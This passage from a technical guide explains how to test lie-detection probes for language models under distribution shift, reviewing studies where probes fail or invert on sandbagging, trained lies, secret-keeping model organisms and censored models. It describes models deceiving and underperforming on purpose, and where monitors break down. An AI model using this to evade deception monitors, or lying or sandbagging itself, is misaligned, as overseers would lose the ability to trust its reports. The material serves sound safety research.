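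*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a more basic obstacle. Researchers lack examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable misaligned model that lies strategically about its goals. Catching one such model would not show how a probe would respond to its other lies or to a later model's lies. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and lie more obviously than it would in real use.

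The nearest substitutes are experiments on lies with unfamiliar motives, on models trained to lie, and on censored models that companies have released. Most of these experiments use lie detectors, so AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest replies.

### Lies told for a different reason

One of the most heavily re-tested lie detectors is a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes the probe's training data, which are built from 306 true facts. Each fact appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, cut off a few words before its end. The two replies are identical, so the probe can only learn from the effect of the instruction.

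The probe nevertheless worked on lies that served a goal, with AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets that included sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation) and concealing insider trading. Its detection rate at a fixed cut-off was less consistent. The published probe caught 96% of lies in role-play scenarios at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues got only 73.2% after correcting how the cut-off was set. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, rebuilt the probe and caught 86.7%, with an AUROC of 0.963.

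In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got much less consistent results. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. It was 0.984 when the model had been told to convince the user of something false, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on MASK questions that pressured the model to lie. Ceiling probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations held a usable signal.

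One MASK question suggests what went wrong. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may do this when the model's role calls for a lie. If so, it was tracking the prescribed answer, as the ally-trained probes did in Jayabahu's game.

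Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, makes such differences easier to study. It contains lies written by open-weight models in six settings, which vary why the model lies and what it lies about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of those settings. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, the collection of truthful and dishonest replies used for the Cundy probe. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model.

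| Setting | What prompts the lie | Frozen probe, 20% / 66% depth | Ceiling probe, 20% / 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | An instruction to persuade the user of a false claim about the model | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Training to deny knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | A harmful purpose behind the question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
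| Harm pressure, knowledge | A question about whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The last row shows a strong inversion, which also appeared with probes other than logistic regression. Moustafa and colleagues tried six kinds of frozen probe at both depths, and eleven of the twelve scores were between 0.12 and 0.19. They report that Liars' Bench found 0.12 for a similar probe on Llama-3.3-70B. A safety-trained assistant is expected to avoid sharing hazardous knowledge, so a probe that tracks expected behaviour could rate a false denial as honest. But the probes scored between 0.35 and 0.54 on Gemma-2-27B, so the strength of the inversion depends on the model.

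The ceiling probes in the table aren't an exact comparison, because they read the answer to a follow-up question about deception instead of the reply itself.

Detectors more powerful than a linear probe also perform worse on types of lie they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts by whether they contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types of lie in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

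Transfer in this experiment depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability in ASCII tasks also worked when models deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors can learn much more complicated patterns than a linear probe can, so the simplicity of linear probes can't be the only reason for poor transfer to new lies.

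### Lies that come from training

A test may include only lies elicited by prompts, even if the developer is worried about lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, they wrote 64 system prompts that used pressure, role-play or direct instruction to make models answer trivia questions falsely. For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For example, one type has secret knowledge of the user's gender, and another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English. The models discuss these behaviours in their written reasoning but deny them in their replies.

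The next table reports medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.50. The last detector uses the model's probabilities of saying "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions instead of a probe.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
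|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Cooney probe ("Did you lie?") | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained each detector afresh on every model organism, so the drops don't come from applying an old probe to changed weights. The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe did much worse at the cut-off, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat replies. Its AUROC, which measures only ranking, didn't show that it was almost useless for flagging lies.

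The probes also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to tell an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without the fine-tuning. The Cooney probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its failure on the fine-tuned model seems to come from the fine-tuning. Testing on a new reason for lying would have revealed the Goldowsky-Dill probe's weakness, but testing only on prompted lies could have missed the Cooney probe's.

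Using a stronger model may not solve this problem. Detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models, but the researchers tested trained lies only on the two closely related Qwen models.

Casademunt and colleagues studied falsehoods that no researcher had deliberately added. Some Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these topics but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that the models had learned the facts. The researchers trained probes on unrelated facts, using instructions to give either accurate or inaccurate information, and then applied the probes to the models' answers to 90 questions.

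| Result | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untruthful answers flagged | 85.7% | 68.7% |
| Truthful answers flagged | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The researchers set both cut-offs to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, but the larger model's probe flagged 43% of truthful answers on the censored topics. An accurate test of false alarms on everyday chat therefore did not predict the rate on sensitive questions.

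Other validation results were too pessimistic. On TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of only 0.606 and 0.527, and on answers to ten development questions about censored topics they scored about 0.55. A developer who relied on these results would have rejected two moderately useful detectors. The comparison isn't exact, because the final results use balanced accuracy and exclude answers whose honesty was ambiguous. The researchers also used the development questions to help choose the layer and training prompt, so the final topics weren't entirely new.

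These models are in public use, but the experiment differs from live monitoring because the researchers selected questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, instead of sampling what users ask. Asking each model to assess its own answers as if another model had written them is also simpler than using the probe, and it worked much better on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one. The two models reached balanced accuracies of 86.3% and 83.2% with this method.

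### Probes in a lie-detection contest

Some failures depend on the model, even when the training method is the same. In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a contest in which 19 teams submitted lie detectors. The detectors had to work on three model families and two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part, published AUROCs for the organisers' baseline probes.

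| Baseline probe | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.464 to 0.617 |
| Follow-up question | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.480 to 0.583 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.495 to 0.705 |

The follow-up probe design scored 0.480 for Qwen on Notus, but a developer who tested the probe only on Qwen and Iris would have considered it nearly perfect.

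After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes, without retraining them, on a collection of 28 deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one. A single inversion is weak evidence with this many datasets, because a probe that only guessed would show at least one about half the time at the usual 5% threshold with no correction. All five probes are less likely to have done so by chance, and EleutherAI describes several of the inversions as systematic.

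In the team's final entry, a separate language model judged whether each reply was deceptive. The linear probe contributed only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check. The entry's average AUROC of 0.945 mostly reflects how well the judge could check facts, not how reliable the probe was.

### Wrong labels and models that don't hold the belief

Some of these apparent failures may not be real, because the model may not have been lying. Audits of the datasets give this some support. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answer keys for Llama-3.3-70B's responses in the multiple-choice harm-pressure setting of Liars' Bench. Its judgements differed from the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

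In the worst case, every disagreement means that the label is reversed. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only

1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765

Errors on that scale could explain much of the gap between a perfect score and the ceiling probes' 0.75 and 0.82 on Mistral, but not a score near 0.13 in the other harm-pressure setting. Random labelling errors would push a perfect detector below 0.5 only if the error rates in the two groups added up to more than 100%. But a systematic mistake could also push it below 0.5, such as labelling replies by the assistant's belief when a persona's belief should count.

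Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with labels. When GPT-5 reviewed their candidate lies with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of the labels. In one experiment, they starred the correct answers in a prompt's examples, then starred a wrong answer to a new question. If the model chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star, they counted the explanation as a lie. But the model may not have known why it chose that answer, in which case it was making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. A detector can't learn to recognise deliberate concealment from examples like these.

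Model organisms may also lack the beliefs they deny. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found little evidence that most held the assumed beliefs. One earlier model, trained to believe that every user is female, still assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

Their own model organisms provide a stronger test. For instance, a model that believes the user is female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into a language that marks the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the two versions of the gender-secret model acted on the intended belief 60% and 78% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. The probes did badly on these models too, so missing beliefs probably don't explain the whole drop.

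There is also good evidence that the censored models knew many of the facts. After Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on general honesty data that didn't mention the censored topics, the share of relevant facts it revealed over ten attempts per question rose from 26% to 73%.

A correctly labelled lie can still be detectable for the wrong reason. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. Half the questions were ones it reliably answered correctly, so those denials counted as lies. Three other models read the conversations and distinguished the lies from the other replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own ability to answer each question to guess whether Gemma could. A probe could detect that a question is easy without detecting that the reply is a lie.

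### How well one test ranks ten probes

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski and colleagues, compares ten probes, which allows a small calculation of how well each test predicts performance in real use. If the persona test with a shared prompt stands in for difficult real use, the most predictive of the other tests is the one that ranks the probes most similarly on Llama-3.3-70B.

Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If d is the difference between a probe's ranks on two tests, n is the number of probes, and there are no ties, then

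ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

For the persona test with separate prompts, the squared differences add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/990 = 0.65. Some probes tied on two of the other tests, so those calculations use the tied probes' average rank.

| Test | Rank correlation, all ten probes | Without von Klinski and colleagues' new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, separate prompts | 0.65 | 0.52 |
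| Persona's belief | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Compliance | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| Likelihood | 0.07 | −0.20 |

The persona test with separate prompts was the best predictor, though in this small sample its low scores were more reliable than its high ones. Of the seven probes that scored above 0.85 on it, five stayed above 0.8 with the shared prompt and two inverted. The three probes that scored low on it all stayed below 0.7 with the shared prompt.

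Part of the correlation arises because both persona tests use exactly the same false replies and prompts. The likelihood, compliance and belief tests use entirely different questions, so predicting failures from their results is harder.

Ten probes are also too few to establish which test predicts best. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and the interval for 0.07 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. Removing the Cundy probe raises the correlation for compliance from 0.14 to 0.42. The probes aren't independent, since several share training data or come from the same researchers. The stand-in for real use is a test on one model, with true replies that the persona wouldn't normally give.

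Even a very good test might not achieve a correlation much higher than 0.65. Natarajan and colleagues split each of their datasets in half and ranked 16 probes on both halves. The rank correlation between halves averaged 0.69, but it ranged from 0.99 for instructed deception to 0.20 for a MASK set on which the probes generally did badly. Those were different probes on a different model, but the result shows how unstable rankings can be even within one dataset.

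The compliance test is still useful despite its low rank correlation, because it revealed a weakness that most of the probes shared. Developers can use such a test to find what to fix in the training data, even if it can't predict which of the failing probes will do best elsewhere.

### What the failures had in common

Most of the large failures occurred when the model had a different reason to give a false answer, such as to protect a company, keep a secret or avoid giving harmful help. The sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied fit the same pattern, because probes that worked on ordinary facts performed close to chance when the user wanted a wrong answer.

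Of the five axes, the attributed speaker and the format come closest to capturing this change, but only if the new role or conversation gives the model a reason to say something false. Putting ordinary facts into a chat template wouldn't have revealed why the probe scored the Boeing spokesperson's honest answer as deceptive. Instructions and personas matter for the same reason. Many of these probes were trained on the contrast between an honest instruction and a deceptive one. That contrast no longer distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones when both follow the same prompt.

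Topic alone seems to have mattered less. The detectors that transferred from ASCII tasks to chess handled a large change of topic, but the model was hiding an ability in both cases. Natarajan and colleagues also found that changing the facts in the training data had little effect on performance, but this evidence is weakened because their training replies were the same under both instructions whatever the topic. The false alarms on censored subjects show that topic can still matter, especially at a fixed cut-off.

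Polarity is harder to assess because these experiments rarely varied it separately. It may have contributed to the contest results. Many of the lies in the development data reject a true statement with words such as "False" or "The statement is incorrect", so a probe could have learned to associate lying with denial. Language was tested even less, since the probe experiments were almost entirely in English. They give no reason to think that a probe will work in another language, or that language is a common cause of failure.

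The evidence on conversation length is also thin. Most of the tests end soon after the lie, but an AI agent may work for hours and then mislead its user by leaving something out of its final report. EleutherAI points out that such a report may contain no clearly false claim, which makes the deception hard to label and to detect. A truth probe that scores individual statements could rate every sentence as true and miss the deception.

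## Choose the axes and run the test

A shift test takes six steps:

1. Describe the intended use, including the model, the text the probe will read, what counts as an error or a lie, and how many false alarms its users will tolerate.
2. List the rival labels that match truth in the available training data.
3. For each rival, find an axis or a kind of item on which it disagrees with truth.
4. Decide which axes to vary in the training data and which to hold out.
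5. Fix the layer, token position and threshold without using the test data.
6. Score the frozen probe in every test condition, and train a ceiling probe for comparison.

The description comes first because it determines which rivals matter. Testers who start from existing datasets usually hold out the topic, because most datasets are organised by topic. Setting the false-alarm limit at the start also prevents the tester from choosing one that the probe happens to meet.

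### Train on an axis or hold it out

Training on an axis can fix a known failure. Adding negated statements to the training data reduces inversion, and von Klinski and colleagues fixed their probe's dependence on compliance by adding forced wrong answers. But a test on that axis then measures only how well the probe handles a change it has already seen. For example, *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 within both affirmative and negated statements for a frozen probe on Qwen3-32B. The probe's training data included both polarities, so the score confirms the fix but doesn't measure how the probe would handle an unfamiliar change.

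*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of such a repair. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than falsehoods, but the choice was the same. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, while the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
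|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, which weights tokens by learned importance | Short | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Same design | Short and long | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window counts | Short | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | Short | 0.0% | 43.97% |

Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated the misses but took 22 times the training resources. The windowed design did almost as well without training on long prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues developed new designs because earlier ones had failed on long prompts. When results on an axis influence a probe's design in this way, the axis can stop being a fair test of unfamiliar changes, even if it never enters the training data.

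A tester can also train on some values of an axis and hold out others. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu trained a probe on two of the four templates for the task where the model must infer the secret bit. The frozen probe scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward. All four templates require the same kind of comparison, so these scores are evidence of transfer to new wording but not to new kinds of inference.

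A reasonable default is to train on changes that will certainly occur in use and are easy to label, and to hold out at least one whole axis to stand in for changes nobody has foreseen. If the probe fails on that axis and the tester adds it to the training data, the next version needs a different held-out axis. Success after joint training, as with the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every domain, does not replace a test on a held-out axis.

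### A repair that keeps the test data separate

Some repairs don't need examples of the new condition. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. To improve transfer, they restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most.

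They chose the components in two ways. The first was a greedy search, which repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. For the second, they gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in each of two runs.

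| Probe | Use of labelled target data | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components rated by GPT-5-mini | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components from greedy search | Chose the components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Ceiling probe | Trained the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search used target data, so its scores don't estimate performance on an unfamiliar dataset. Yoo and Skapars call these scores an upper bound. They selected components without the examples used for scoring, so the scores are a fair guide to performance on more data of the same kind.

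The GPT-5-mini method used no target data to choose components, so its gains are better evidence of a repair. It closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The third dataset was a weak test because the original probe already scored 0.874 there. The study used one model and one training set, and took its layer from Ying and colleagues' comparison of transfer across domains. A tester who tries the method should therefore expect uneven improvement, but can still use the target condition as a held-out test.

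### Choose the layer and threshold

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares three ways to choose a model's settings when it has to work on unfamiliar data. The first scores the settings on new examples of the same kinds as the training data. The second leaves out each kind of training data in turn, trains on the rest, and averages the scores on the kinds left out. The third scores the settings on labelled data from the test condition, which the paper calls an oracle.

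For truth probes, the first method can select one of the early layers where probes that Poulis and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements inverted on negated ones. Choosing the layer where true and false statements are most distinct doesn't solve the problem either, because that layer differed from task to task. The oracle would avoid the bad layers but inflate the score.

The second method suits a shift test better. Suppose a tester wants to hold out language and has English training data covering three topics and both polarities. At each layer, the tester trains probes with one topic or one polarity missing and scores them on the missing part. The tester then picks the layer with the best average score among those with no inversions, and retrains there on all the English data. The tester doesn't use data from the other languages to choose the layer.

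The data used to choose the layer should also separate truth from other features the probe might track. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* initially chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out examples of the training data. For one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, this rule selected layer 4 of 80. The researchers switched to layer 22, which did best on a separate role-play dataset. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.862 on personas with separate prompts but fell from 0.472 to 0.438 with a shared persona prompt, so the new layer may have improved only the probe's ability to distinguish the prompts.

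The threshold needs its own data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. With 1,000 replies, only ten would be above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of 5,000 would narrow that to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

The replies used to set the threshold should not come from the test set. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and tested it only on coding prompts, so their test could show whether the threshold held up on a different kind of prompt.

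### One shift at a time or several together

The simplest design changes one axis at a time. With five axes, this takes six test conditions, the training condition plus one for each change. A low score is easy to trace to the axis that changed. But users' inputs often differ from the training data in several ways at once, and a probe can pass all six tests and still fail when two axes change together.

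For example, suppose the average scores of true and false statements are 5 standard deviations apart in the training condition, and negation and a chat format each reduce this gap by 3. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is Φ(gap/√2).

| Condition | Gap between true and false | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, bare statement | 5 | 1.00 |
| Negated, bare statement | 2 | 0.92 |
| Affirmative, in a chat | 2 | 0.92 |
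| Negated, in a chat | −1 | 0.24 |

Each shift alone removes 60% of the gap but lowers AUROC by only 0.08, because AUROC changes little while the two groups are far apart. Reporting the gap as well as the AUROC would show how little margin remains. Real losses may not add up this simply, so the tester still has to measure the shifts together.

The broadest evidence on combined shifts comes from image classifiers. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference. If probes behave similarly, a tester who finds a shift that causes severe failure should fix that failure before testing combinations that include the shift.

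Even a test of every combination can miss a rival label that the tester hasn't listed. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that such a label caused the Cooney probe to fail with personas on Gemma 4.

Testing all combinations of five axes requires 32 cells. If that is too many, the tester can run only the training condition, the five single changes and the ten pairs, which makes 16 cells. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. This offers some support for stopping at pairs, though nobody has shown that probe failures follow the same pattern.

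An even smaller design needs only six cells: the training condition and five cells that each change three axes.

- Topic, format and polarity
- Format, polarity and language
- Polarity, language and speaker
- Language, speaker and topic
- Speaker, topic and format

For any two axes, these six cells include all four combinations of changed and unchanged. Testers can use this design to look for failures with few tests, but a low score could come from any of the three changes or from a combination of them. The tester would then have to run the simpler cells to find the cause.

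### How many items the test needs

Five axes with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 cells. With 100 facts per cell, each in a true and a false version, the test has

32 × 100 × 2 = 6,400 inputs

The familiar and new topics each need their own 100 facts, so the test requires 200 facts. Each fact appears in 16 cells.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new sample of items. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) derives a widely used formula for AUROC by Hanley and McNeil. If A is the AUROC and a cell has n₁ true and n₀ false items,

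SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random true items both score above one random false item, and Q₂ is the chance that one random true item scores above two random false ones. Common approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For A = 0.9 and 100 items of each kind, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so

SE² = (0.09 + 0.81 + 4.22) / 10,000 = 0.000512

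and the standard error is about 0.023. A 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. At an AUROC of 0.5 the standard error is larger, about 0.041.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but these are not. If the model doesn't know where a city is, the probe may fail on every version of that fact, including the translated and negated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures the effect of such grouping on language-model benchmarks. One maths benchmark's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. For a reading test with many questions per passage, it was 3.05 times as large.

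To allow for this, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples facts instead of inputs:

1. Draw 100 facts at random from each topic's 100, allowing repeats.
2. Include every version of each fact drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Recalculate the AUROC of every cell and any averages.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each result as its interval.

Resampling inputs separately would treat "Paris is in France" and "París está en Francia" as independent evidence, which would usually make the intervals for averages across cells too narrow. Within a single cell, the true and false versions of a fact also share the peculiarities of that fact, which can make the formula's estimate too large or too small.

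The tester should score the frozen and ceiling probes on the same resampled facts. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between two AUROCs as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both AUROCs have a standard error of 0.023 and their correlation is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.021, compared with 0.033 if they were independent. The ceiling probe needs training data from the shifted condition. If there are no spare facts, the tester can train it on 80 of the 100 facts and score it on the other 20, rotating the split until every fact has been scored. All versions of a fact must stay on the same side of each split.

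### What to report

An average can hide a complete failure. Suppose that two probes each have 32 test cells.

| Probe | Cell scores | Average AUROC | Worst cell | Inverted cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 in all 32 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 in 31, 0.05 in one | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1 |

Probe B looks as good as probe A on average, but it would be much worse in use if its inverted cell contains the conversations in which the assistant is most likely to lie. Averages can hide failures in real probes too. One simple linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a weighted error of 6.18% but missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. Their weighting counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That may be sensible for a large service, but it makes the average a poor guide to how well the probe detects any one kind of attack.

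A report should therefore give the following for every cell:

- The number of facts and the number of inputs.
- The AUROC of the frozen probe and of the ceiling probe, with intervals.
- The share of true items flagged and of false items caught at the fixed threshold.

It should also name the worst cell and list every inversion. The tester should allow for chance, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If all 32 cells had a true AUROC of 0.9, the lowest measured score would typically be about 0.85. A score of 0.45 in one cell is also weak evidence of inversion, because with 100 items of each kind and 32 cells, chance is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 0.38. The tester can check a suspicious cell with new facts.

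### A question-answering service in several languages

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer factual questions in English, Spanish, Hindi and Turkish, and wants a probe to flag wrong answers for human review. Some customers mix Hindi with English. The label is whether the model's own answer is correct, not whether the model represents it as true, so the test needs answers that the model wrote.

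Language comes first because it applies to every customer's message, and both the model's knowledge and the probe's accuracy can vary with it. Topic comes next because error probes often transfer poorly from general knowledge to specialist subjects. Format matters less because the answers are short, but some customers ask follow-up questions. Polarity mainly affects "yes" and "no" answers. The speaker comes last because the service has no persona and its customers want correct answers, though a few will suggest a wrong one.

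Holding out a language or topic doesn't show whether a probe detects correctness or instead detects the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. Difficulty alone might account for much of a probe's performance. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict, from a model's activations for the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When they transferred a detector for Qwen2.5-7B between four question sets, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88. Including the answer raised the range to 0.75–0.93. A detector that reads only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, right or wrong, so most of this performance didn't depend on checking the answer.

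For each question, the company should therefore sample several answers and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. It should separately score wrong answers that the model endorses when asked to check them.

The training data could cover English and Spanish questions on general knowledge, geography and consumer law. The company would hold out Hindi, Turkish, mixed Hindi and English, and medical questions. To choose the layer, it would leave out each training topic and each training language in turn. Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed one layer for all their transfer tests, which also avoided tuning the layer on the target data. The company would set the threshold to flag 5% of correct answers in a separate English and Spanish sample, then report the share of correct answers flagged in each language.

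The main test could have 16 cells, crossing four language conditions (familiar, Hindi, Turkish and mixed) with two topic conditions (familiar and medical) and two formats (single questions and follow-ups). If the model is right 90% of the time, getting 100 wrong answers in each cell takes about 1,000 answers per cell, or 16,000 in total. Fluent speakers should check the labels. The bootstrap should resample by question, so that all translations of a question and all answers to it stay together.

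If the frozen probe fails in Turkish but the ceiling probe works, adding Turkish to the training data is a sensible fix, but the company would then need another held-out language to test the new probe. If both probes fail, more probe training is unlikely to be enough, so the company should send Turkish answers to reviewers or check them against a trusted source.

### A monitor for an assistant's lies

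Suppose a developer wants to catch lies told by an English-speaking assistant that can take on roles written by business customers. The developer judges lies by the assistant's default beliefs, not the role's, as von Klinski and colleagues do. To label replies, the developer can follow a procedure from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, asking each question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and having another model review any contradiction.

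The order of the axes is almost the reverse of the order for the question-answering service.

| Priority | Question-answering service | Lie monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Speaker |
| 2 | Topic | Format |
| 3 | Format | Polarity |
| 4 | Polarity | Topic |
| 5 | Speaker | Language |

Speaker comes first because most large failures of existing probes occurred when the reason for lying changed. The test therefore has to include roles that call for a false answer. Format is second because a lie may appear in the middle of a long reply. Polarity is third because many lies are denials, such as "I didn't delete the file." Topic matters less if the model knows the relevant facts, although sensitive subjects need their own check for false alarms. The assistant works only in English, so language can be tested later.

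The developer should train the probe on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts, with both affirmative and negated claims. The lies in the training data might be told under sales pressure or to keep a secret. The developer would hold out all examples that involve hiding a mistake, and would not use them even to choose the layer. To choose the layer, the developer can train on the sales examples and test on the secret-keeping ones, then do the reverse.

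The main test could cross the reason for lying (familiar or new), the position of the claim (at the end or followed by other text) and polarity. Each of the eight combinations would have 100 honest and 100 dishonest replies, for 1,600 in total. Where possible, the developer should sample each prompt repeatedly until the model produces both kinds of reply, because an honest reply copied from another prompt may be out of character. A bootstrap would resample whole scenarios, with all their replies.

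The developer could set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chat replies, but even that may be too many. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies and the probe catches 90 of them, it will also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. The developer should also measure false alarms on honest replies given under pressure, since a probe that detects the pressure could stay within the 1% limit on ordinary chat and still flag most of those honest replies.

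If the probe's scores invert in any cell, the developer should not use the probe alone for that kind of conversation. If the probe passes, the developer should run it once, without further changes, on a model trained to lie, because probes that detect prompted lies can miss lies a model was trained to tell.
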